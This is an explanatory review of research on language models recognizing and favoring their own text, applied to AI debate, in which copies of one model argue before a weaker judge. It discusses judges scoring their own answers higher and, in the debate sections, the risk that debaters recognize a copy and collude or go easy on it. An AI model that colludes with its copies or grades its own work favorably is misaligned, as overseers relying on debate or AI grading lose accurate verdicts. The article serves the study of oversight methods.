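# Language models recognizing and favoring their own outputs, and what it means for debate between copies

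## Self-recognition, self-preference and debate between copies

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can sometimes tell text they generated from text by other models or people, an ability called self-recognition. They also often grade their own text higher than text from other sources, a tendency called self-preference. Both matter for AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The debaters are usually copies of one model, so a debater that can recognize its own text might also recognize its opponent.

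### Models as graders

Researchers used to evaluate machine-written text with human judges or formulas that count matching words. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on natural-language generation (NLG) from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of papers used a language model as the judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the model's verdicts against people's.

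The judge is often the same model that wrote the text, or one from the same family. In health research, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 49 studies used judges from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 of those used judges from no other family. When one GPT model grades another's text, the two have much the same training data and therefore the same gaps, so the judge will pass errors that both models miss. These shared gaps can raise scores much as favoritism does, even though no favoritism is involved.

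Models also grade outputs during training, and those grades shape the next model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses and that these rankings can be used to train future Claude models. *AudioRSI* (2026), a training method for models that reason about sound, uses a copy of the model being trained as the critic. The copy compares two lines of reasoning, and its verdict becomes part of the reward. This removes the need for an outside judge, but if the critic favors its own habits, training will strengthen them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, raise the same concern about models that take part in their own improvement.

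### What the two terms mean

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined self-recognition as a model's ability to distinguish its own outputs from text by other models or humans, and self-preference as a model's favoring its own outputs over such text. Both definitions describe behavior and don't imply that a model has any notion of itself. A text counts as the model's own if the same underlying model generated it, even in a different conversation. A copy is likewise any other running instance of that model, perhaps with a different prompt.

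By these definitions, a model can show either effect without the other. Suppose a model tends to summarize news stories in two short sentences with a number in the first. As a judge, it may give high marks to any summary in that style because its training rewarded the style. It will then favor its own summaries even if it can identify them no better than chance. But the same model could also learn to recognize its summaries by the early number and still grade only on whether the facts match the article, which would be recognition without preference. Panickssery and colleagues argue that recognition contributes to preference, but they needed experiments to support this because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

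In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models wrote nothing, so there was no writing style to identify them by, but a simple classifier still named the right model from its choices 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. When the models judged the selections without labels, their apparent self-preference vanished once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. Because a classifier rather than the judges identified the models, the experiment shows only that authorship can be detectable without leading to favoritism. The researchers then added labels, some of them false. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections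 labeled as their own than to those labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

A strong model may also rank its own answer first because it is the best one, so self-preference is harmful only when the model's own answer is worse or wrong. One way to get closer to measuring harmful self-preference is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight recent models and 620 questions from practicing physicians. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and its own model ranked it third, the difference is +1. The average difference was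 +1.22 places, and all eight models favored their own answers, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom. The subtraction cancels out the quality of the answer, but it does not remove the effect of a model's blind spots, because a model that makes a mistake is also likely to overlook it when grading.

### Pairwise and individual tests

Experiments on self-recognition and self-preference mostly use two formats. In a pairwise test, researchers show the model two texts, one of its own and one from an unnamed source. They ask which one it wrote to measure self-recognition, and which one is better to measure self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in its answer. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so they took the probabilities of the two options and rescaled them to add up to one. If the model gives 0.60 to its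 own text and 0.15 to the other, with the rest spread over irrelevant continuations, its confidence in its own text is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8.

Judges also favor certain positions, regardless of the text in them. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Some newer judges are no better. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two summaries changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever summary came second in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict changed in only 142 comparisons, and it favored the second summary much less strongly.

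The standard remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average. Say a model's confidence in its own text is 0.8 when that text comes first and 0.5 when it comes second:

(0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65

An even split would be 0.5, so the model favors its own text by 0.15, and the remaining gap between the two orders comes from position. A judge that only favors whichever text comes first might score 0.9 when its own text is first and 0.1 when it is second. These average to 0.5, correctly showing no preference for its own text.

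Averaging the scores from the two orders can hide the effect of order. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 also average 0.65, but that model picks its own text in one order and the rival's in the other. Panickssery and colleagues therefore also ran a stricter count that excluded every pair on which the model's choice changed with the order. Both effects remained, but for a judge like Llama 2 this means discarding about nine preferences in ten.

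In an individual test, the model sees one text. For self-recognition it answers yes or no to whether it wrote the text, and for self-preference it gives a score, say from one to five. The probabilities again give more information than the answer alone, so a model that puts 0.6 on a four and 0.4 on a five gets a score of 4.4. Recognition is harder in this format because the model has nothing to compare the text with. The results are also more affected by a model's general tendencies, such as GPT-4's extreme reluctance in the 2024 study to claim any text, including its own. Panickssery and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the model's confidence on its own text by the sum of its confidence on that text and on a rival's. If a model gives a 3% chance that it wrote its own summary and a 1% chance that it wrote the rival's, the corrected figure is 0.75, even though it would answer no to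 both.

For everyday grading, the individual format takes less work. Ten answers need ten gradings, while comparing them all in pairs needs 45 comparisons, or 90 if each pair is judged in both orders. This probably explains why 42 of the 49 health studies that Li and colleagues reviewed relied on individual grading.

### How AI debate works

People can train a model by rating its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed getting around this limit by having a second AI system look for flaws that the human would miss.

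In their game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater's only goal is to raise its own chance of winning. In the original version, the two may give the same answer. Later experiments often assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, to check whether the judge picks the right one.

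Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska. The other says Bali, and the judge leans that way because it sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of any of this beforehand, and doesn't need to hear about the beaches or the February weather. A short exchange is enough because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case. The game depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as a hypothesis to test.

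They do have a theorem about an idealized version. Write H for a judge who can check simple things quickly, and q for the question. If one debater makes a statement x and nobody replies, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x that H accepts". Add an opponent who makes a reply y, and the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or in words, there is a statement x that the judge still accepts whatever reply y comes back. Each further round adds another layer. With enough rounds and perfect play, the same modest judge can decide every problem in a very large class that computer scientists call PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. The part that matters for copies is the "whatever reply". It stands for an opponent who will find the best objection if there is one. If the opponent holds back, a statement can survive the debate without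 having passed any real test.

The 2018 paper contains one small experiment, which used images of handwritten digits instead of language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one lying, each had to commit to a digit and then took turns revealing the pixels.

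With real arguments, the gains are smaller and depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. People's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer brought no gain. Results were mixed for AI judges without planted beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Those judges probably had many of the facts already and were not much weaker than the debaters, so the study may understate how much debate can help a much weaker judge that lacks the facts.

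### Why the debaters are copies

The rules of debate allow the two debaters to be different models. Debaters are usually copies of one model partly because Irving and colleagues planned to train them through self-play, the method behind the strongest Go and chess programs. A model that practices against itself always has an opponent at its own level. As it gets better at arguing, so does its opponent, and the task gets harder without anyone having to redesign it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes debate as training a model, "Alice", to win against a copy of itself, "Bob", in front of a human judge.

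The other reason for using copies is fairness. If one debater is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and then the judge learns nothing from its win. Giving both debaters the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, makes them equally capable.

Most experiments have also set a model against a copy of itself. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories, of which the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. To measure the benefit, they had each version of the model debate its own copy, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the course of training.

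Irving and colleagues even considered making the two sides more alike by letting each debater read the other's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) from earlier turns. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. They did warn that debaters might collude, departing from their assigned roles and making the verdict less accurate, but they raised this as a risk of schemes that would reward both sides at once. The reasoning is that with a zero-sum reward, a debater has no reason to go easy on its opponent.

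Whether that holds between copies depends on three things. The first is whether a debater can tell that it faces a copy of itself. Neither of the usual tests matches its situation, because it has its own speeches in front of it and would have to work out whether the same model, instructed to argue the opposite, wrote the other side's. The second is whether a debater that can tell would argue any differently, given that only winning is rewarded. The third is whether developers can remove the ability, or at least block it, if it proves harmful, without making the model worse at everything else.

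## Tests that ask a model whether it wrote a text

The most direct way to test whether a model can recognize its own text is to show it a text and ask whether it wrote it. Researchers have done this since at least 2023, with results ranging from clear success to no better than guessing. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they built the tests, and only some of the tests put the model in a position like a debater's.

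### The 2024 results

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, each with a human-written summary, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize the same articles. They adjusted the punctuation and capitalization of the machine summaries to match the human ones, so that formatting wouldn't reveal the author. When GPT-4 saw one of its own summaries next to one by a human or another model, it picked its own 73.5% of the time overall. The two weaker models also scored above 50% overall, and all three found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own. But Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's.

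When shown only one summary, every model was worse at recognizing its own text, and only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance. GPT-4 tended to deny writing any text, so its ability showed only in the probabilities it gave its answers. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to say they had written text by others. The ranking of the models may depend on the material. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues with pairs of ten-sentence fables, in which GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 and GPT-4 scored below 50%.

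Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) included a recognition task in their Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The model had to tell its own text from a person's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed, with some models scoring clearly above chance.

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that the models they tested could consistently recognize their own answers. They based their test on the security questions that companies use to confirm a customer's identity. Each of ten models wrote 500 questions whose answers should help it recognize itself later, such as a request to choose any entity and describe three of its powers. All ten models then answered a sample of these questions without being told what the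 questions were for. The researchers threw out answers that named a model or company, then showed each model its own answer alongside one, two or four others and asked it to pick its own.

To compare results from two, three and five options, the researchers assumed that a model in effect gives each answer a score and picks the highest. The scores vary randomly along a bell curve, and the curve for the model's own answer is X standard deviations higher. If X is 0, the model is guessing. If X is 1, it should pick its own answer about 76% of the time from two options and about 49% of the time from five, so these two figures reflect the same ability. For most of the models, the tests with different numbers of options gave roughly the same X.

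Some models scored above chance and others well below it. The low scores are more informative, because a model that can't recognize its own text should score near 50%, and one that scores much lower is consistently choosing another model's answer. Davidson and colleagues found that weaker models chose the answers of stronger ones, stronger models chose their own, and the order of preference was much the same whichever model was choosing. The pattern stayed when they asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. A few questions produced recognition above 90%, but often because of obvious habits, such as Llama 3 70B's tendency to compliment the user before answering.

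Picking the best answer would also explain much of the earlier results on news summaries. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models, so if it picked the better summary, it would often have picked its own, while Llama 2 would have picked another model's. GPT-4's modest success with single summaries is harder to explain this way, though it could still have given "yes" a higher probability for summaries it rated as good.

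### How a bias toward "no" affects the score

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects like remote work and renewable energy. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time, and answered whether it had written each one. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

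A model that ignored the text and always answered "no" would score 90%, because only 100 of the 1,000 texts are its own. Most of the ten models scored lower than that.

It doesn't follow that they had no ability. A fairer score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of its own texts that a model claims and the share of other texts that it disclaims:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(yes | own text) + P(no | other text)]

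Any model that ignores the text scores 50% on this measure, however often it says yes. Here is how three invented models would do on the 1,000 texts:

| Model's behavior | Own texts claimed (of 100) | Other texts claimed (of 900) | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Always answers "yes" | 100 | 900 | 10% | 50% |
| Has some real ability | 60 | 180 | 78% | 70% |

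The model with real ability scores 12 points lower on raw accuracy than the model that always says no, so an average accuracy of 82% or 72% doesn't show whether the ten models recognized anything. Better evidence comes from their F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. All ten scored below 30%. A model that claimed every text would score 18%, and the one in the last row of the table would score 35%.

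Answer bias also explains much of the drop on longer texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled most of the 500-word texts as its own, whoever wrote them, which lowered its accuracy to 11.4%. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never labeled any text as their own. In one case, GPT-5's written reasoning was that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain, which is a reason to answer no even when a text resembles its own.

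Bai and colleagues also gave the models a list of all ten candidates and asked which one had written each text. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. With the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with the best-known model families, again judging a text's quality instead of recognizing its author. Some didn't recognize their own names. GPT-5 once ruled out "gpt-5" because it believed that no such model existed yet. A model that doesn't recognize its own name could find a text familiar and still give the wrong answer.

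One way around the bias is to compare the probabilities of "yes" for two texts, as Panickssery and colleagues did and as *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) does. Another is to use balanced accuracy, as Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) did for computer code in *Style, Not Self*. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged solutions to programming problems one at a time, and a third of the solutions were the model's own. Raw accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%, depending mostly on how readily a model said yes. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for that bias, stayed between 49% and 58%, so the models showed little ability to recognize their own code.

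### Quality and length as clues

A pairwise test removes the bias toward "no", since the model has to choose one of the texts, but the model can still choose on another basis, such as which text is better. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, measured how much this matters. They tested 21 models on summaries, open-ended conversation, answers to safety-related questions and code, showing them either one text or two. They measured each model's strength by its rating on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers.

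Accuracy was high against weaker models and fell below chance against stronger ones. In the main pairwise test, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the model's rating exceeded its rival's. The rating gap explained roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in a model's accuracy in both the individual and pairwise tests. The models that most often said they had written their own text also most often called it better.

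To account for quality, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against a rival with the same leaderboard rating. In the main pairwise test, 21 of 23 models came out above chance, 17 of them clearly so. This is the best evidence that some models recognize more than the quality of a text. However, a leaderboard rating measures how good a model is in general, not which of two particular texts is better, and the researchers didn't control for length or the correctness of the answers.

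When Barkhordar and Thapa showed models pairs of code solutions and asked which one they had written, accuracy closely tracked length. Across 14 pairings of models, a model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time, but always picking the longer solution would have scored 97.5% on the same pairs, because GPT-5's was nearly always longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.9% against DeepSeek-V3, whose code was shorter than its own, and 31.5% against GPT-5, whose code was longer.

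Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and other documentation, renamed the variables and standardized the layout, without changing what the code did. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to chance, and the other two followed a length difference that remained after the cleanup. A simple classifier trained on the code could still tell the authors apart in most pairs, so the code contained information about authorship that the models weren't using. In an early version of a related task, the prompt leaked the answer by listing the authors' names in the same order as their solutions, and most models scored between 86% and 99% from the order alone.

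This doesn't rule out recognition in ordinary prose, where a model has more freedom over content and wording. Four of the five models were also small or fast, or did no step-by-step reasoning, and the test allowed only a one-word answer.

Longer texts haven't consistently made recognition easier, even though they contain more clues. Davidson and colleagues found that longer answers strengthened whatever preference a model had for the first or last option. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (2025), Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and another change part of it, then asked the first model to find the changed part. Across six models and 36,000 stories, the models did better than chance, but they did worse on longer stories, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find. This task differs somewhat from recognizing a whole text, because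 any careful reader might notice a sudden change of style.

### When the other text is human

Models do best at recognizing their own text when it is tested against human text, but these tests are the least useful for debate. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence summaries of news stories, one at a time, with about 30 from each source. The model put the probability that it had written a summary at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for the human ones. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base model, the version of Llama before it was trained to be an assistant. It seems to have recognized text that it could have written, whether or not it had.

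*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task from Laine and colleagues for 18 models, the newest being GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model first continues a passage from its opening 128 characters, and the researchers pair its version with the human original. In one half of the task, the model has to say which of the two writers it is. In the other half, it sees a second pair and has to match each text to one of the writers from the first. The model can do this by comparing styles, without working out which writer it is.

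Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 out of 100 on every ability in the benchmark, including recognition, where 50 is chance. Its overall score was 66.1, against 63.6 for GPT-5 with reasoning turned on, but these scores average recognition with 14 other abilities, such as understanding other people's beliefs. Three people who tried the recognition task in a pilot made no mistakes.

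A model could score perfectly at distinguishing its own text from human text without being able to distinguish it from another model's. It only has to detect which text is machine-written, and recent models are very good at that. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models more than 36,000 documents from public collections, one at a time. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-generated ones and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. This ability doesn't help a debater tell its own text from its opponent's, because the opponent is always a machine too.

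### Naming the lab behind a text

A second experiment by Desai and colleagues, released in December 2026, tests something closer to what a debater would need, and its results differ from those Bai and colleagues reported a year earlier. Desai's team collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs and asked five recent models to name the author of each text, without a list to choose from. On texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab 99.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon about 98%. GPT-6.1 Sol got only 58.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28.7%.

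The models had to list their evidence before answering, which gives some record of what they relied on. They associated GPT with curly quotation marks and hedged claims, Claude with spaces around dashes and quiet endings, and Gemini with clichés and invented quotes. Such small habits could also appear in a debate speech.

The models still did badly at naming the exact author. Fable 5.2 named the right model for 10.7% of all the texts, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. For those, it tended to name an older model from the same lab. This makes sense if models learn one another's styles from training data, since text by the newest models has had little time to appear there. Naming an older model from the same lab also accounts for some of the contrast with Bai and colleagues, who counted only the exact model as correct. It probably doesn't account for all of it,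 because they saw no improvement when they asked for the model family in a small preliminary test. The newer experiment also used stronger models and let them work through the evidence before answering, but its results can't show which change mattered more.

Nobody asked the models in this experiment whether they had written a text themselves. To conclude from "an Anthropic model wrote this" that "a model like me wrote this", a model also has to know who made it. When Bai and colleagues asked their ten models who they were, nine named the right family every time, and only GLM 4.5 sometimes called itself Claude. A current Claude model therefore probably has what it needs to recognize text from its own family. It is much more doubtful that it could tell a copy of itself from another Claude model. It could also mistake another company's text for Claude's, since Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Gemini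 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude.

### Which of these conditions a debate resembles

A debater can compare its opponent's speeches with its own, as in a pairwise test. But it already knows which speeches are its own, so picking the better text won't tell it whether a copy wrote its opponent's. Better or worse speeches might suggest a different model, but speeches of equal quality could come from a copy or from any rival of similar strength.

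Debates also differ from these tests in how the conversation is laid out. St. Amand and colleagues compared texts placed inside a user's message with texts presented as the model's own earlier replies. Models generally recognized their own text better in the user's message. With a single text presented as the model's own earlier reply, recognition was close to chance when the other possible author was an equally strong model. In a typical debate, the debater's speeches would be its own earlier replies, and its opponent's would arrive in messages from outside. Their tests put both texts in the same position, so they didn't measure how well a model recognizes its own text in this mixed layout.

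Different instructions may also make two copies write differently. When G. had Llama 3.1 70B write summaries as a pirate, the same model without that role assigned a probability of 0.05 to having written them. For summaries written as a librarian, the probability was 0.89. Debaters usually receive much the same instructions apart from the side they must defend, so their styles should differ less than in the pirate example, but arguing opposite sides could still make their writing less alike.

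The largest difference between these tests and a debate is that every test above asks the model directly about authorship. Nobody asks a debater who wrote the other speeches, so a model that answers correctly in a test might never consider the question while trying to win an argument. But a model can respond differently to its own text without saying that it recognizes it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models' next-word predictions are more certain after their own text than after another model's. Also, most of the test results above are for models without special training in recognizing their own text, and fine-tuning can improve this ability considerably.

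## Evidence from inside the model

Asking a model whether it wrote a text tests only the answer it gives. Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can also record its activations at each layer, or stage of processing, and the probability it gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They can then change the activations to see whether the answer changes. These methods help explain how a model recognizes its own text, and can reveal a reaction to that text that never appears in the model's answers.

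A model could identify its own text in at least three ways. It may recognize the style it learned in training. It may find the text unsurprising because it would have predicted the same words. Or it may internally represent some text as "mine", regardless of how the text reads. In a debate, a model could use style or low surprise to tell that its opponent is a copy. The "mine" representation might not help if it covers only what the model wrote in the current conversation.

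### Recognition without the easy clues

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery compared a small chat model with its base model in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They used two sets of news summaries, one of answers based on Wikipedia articles, and one of continuations of passages from Reddit and other sources. In pairwise tests, the chat model could tell its own text from human text in all four sets, and from other models' text in three. But its own text was often the longer of the two, and it was using length to choose.

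The researchers then cut all the texts to the same length. The chat model could still tell its own text from a human's, but it mostly lost the ability to tell its own text from another chat model's. On the Wikipedia answers, its accuracy against human text went up, because the human answers had been longer and the length had misled it.

The base model failed these tests. It did worse on the untrimmed news summaries than on the trimmed ones, partly because it misread length as a cue. It took the longer summary to be someone else's, when it was usually its own. The chat model got this right, which suggests that it learned what its own answers look like during post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. But a habit of picking the longer text would have produced the same result, so the scores on trimmed texts are better evidence of self-recognition.

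In individual tests, the chat model scored 57.2% and 61.0% on the news summaries and 65.8% on the continuations, all above chance. It scored 52.3% on the Wikipedia answers, which could be luck. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. When the researchers withheld the original article and the instructions, the chat model could no longer recognize its summaries, but it did just as well on the longer continuations. A short summary contains little style, so the model had probably recognized its own summaries by the facts it would have picked from the article.

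Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether the model was choosing the text it could predict more easily. They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually appear. The chat model's own texts had lower perplexity than the human ones in all four sets, but its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity (at most 0.16). In most comparisons, it would have done better by picking the text with the lower perplexity. This favors familiarity of style over low perplexity as the explanation for its answers.

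### A vector for authorship

To find out how the model arrived at these answers, the researchers collected 290 pairs of its own and human texts that it had judged correctly. They recorded its activations as it was about to answer, averaged them separately for the two kinds of text, and subtracted:

v = average activation for own texts − average activation for human texts

The result is a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to or subtract from the model's activations. They removed the parts of it that only reflected answering "A", "yes" or "I". Adding the remaining vector near the middle of the network made the model claim it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. When shown a news report about election lawsuits, the model normally guessed that a journalist had written it, but with the vector added it answered, "I think that I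 wrote this!"

Adding a vector strongly enough can produce an answer that the model would never give by itself, so removing the vector is a better test of whether the model uses it. When the researchers removed the vector from the activations, the rate at which the model claimed authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%. Removing it had no effect on the base model or on unrelated questions, such as whether a text contained a person's name, so the vector doesn't just represent a general tendency to agree.

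They also added the vector only to the activations at the words of the text, not at the answer. The model still claimed to have written the text, and in pairwise tests it switched its choice to the text whose activations they had changed. This suggests that the vector affects how the model reads a text as well as what it answers. But erasing the vector from the words of a text lowered the model's confidence in the right answer only 53% to 58% of the time, barely more often than chance, so the model must also use other information.

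The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, like reassuring advice about regaining control of your life, while those that activated it least were rude or technical. Since the researchers built the vector by comparing the model's texts with human ones, it may represent something like "text that an assistant would write". If so, any chatbot's speech in a debate could activate it, whether or not the chatbot was a copy of the model.

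### Surprise and certainty

Low surprise does affect models, even if Llama's answers didn't depend on it much. The evidence comes from entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). If it gives one 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.06 nats.

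In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, then measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's writing were easier to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

The effect was missing in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through each stage of its post-training. The base version showed no effect. After training on example answers, the model became more certain on its own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation. Training on preferred and rejected answers extended the effect to text in the user's part and to plain text,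 and reinforcement learning then increased it. The first two stages used text that the model hadn't written, so the effect can appear without training on the model's own output.

G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, so a token that the model thought unlikely has a high S. They took a fixed text, added one token that was more or less likely, and measured how much the entropy changed at the next step:

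ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The term S − H is the token's surprise minus the average surprise implied by the model's prediction. Since a is positive, unsurprising tokens make the next prediction more certain. This happens in base models too. In the chat format, however, β is strongly negative, so entropy drops even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The model's own text is full of tokens to which it assigned high probability, so its predictions become more certain as it processes that text. Pushing the activations toward higher surprise raised entropy, which shows that surprise is a cause of the change in entropy.

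Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy on its own text even when that text appeared in the user's part of the conversation, where an opponent's speeches usually go, so the same effect could occur in a debate. But the experiment used short factual questions, and nobody has shown that the effect occurs when two copies argue opposite sides.

### The Assistant persona as a reference point

Giving a model a different persona weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to write and read as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. When they gave Llama 3.1 70B eight different personas, its entropy was lowest when the same persona wrote and read the text. Among these matching pairs, entropy was lowest for the default Assistant, the helpful character that post-training creates.

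G. then tested how personas affect the model's claims of authorship. Llama 3.1 70B wrote news summaries as 22 characters, then judged whether it had written them, answering as each of those characters and as the plain Assistant. The character that had written a summary always claimed it more readily than any other character, with an average probability of 0.78. But claims between characters were asymmetric. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

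If low surprise decided the matter, each character would claim whatever text it found easy to predict. That works fairly well for characters close to the Assistant, such as a professor, but badly for pirates and dragons. For them, a better predictor is how much more certain they are than the Assistant on the same text:

advantage = H(Assistant reading the text) − H(character reading the text)

Suppose two texts both have a surprisal of 0.8 nats for the dragon, while for the Assistant the first has 1.2 and the second 0.8. The dragon's advantage over the Assistant is 0.4 nats on the first text and zero on the second, so it should be more likely to claim the first as its own. G. tried 22 other characters as the reference point in place of the Assistant. The Assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

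The model may be comparing two possible authors of the text, its current character and the Assistant. This interpretation is speculative because the evidence is only correlations in one model. It also doesn't explain how the Assistant recognizes its own text, since G. found no reference point that worked for the Assistant.

Famous texts are another problem for explanations based only on surprise. Llama has memorized the Declaration of Independence and predicts it with very low entropy, but it assigns almost no probability to having written it. Entropy may still affect whether the model claims a text. By pushing activations along a direction linked to entropy, G. could move the probability that the model claimed authorship from about 0.05 to 0.99. Most of this effect came from changing the activations on the words before the summary. Changing only the activations on the summary, in either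 direction, made the model less likely to claim its own text.

### Words put into a model's mouth

Researchers can also write part of a model's reply for it, called a prefill, and then ask whether the model meant to say that. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked about it, Claude Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident.

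Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but added an activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the original sentence, before the prefill. The model often said that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the "bread" pattern after the prefill, didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to check the word against what it had been planning to say. Lindsey proposes that some attention heads, the parts of a model that look back at earlier text, compare the intended word with the actual one. This remains a guess, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable even in the best models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1.

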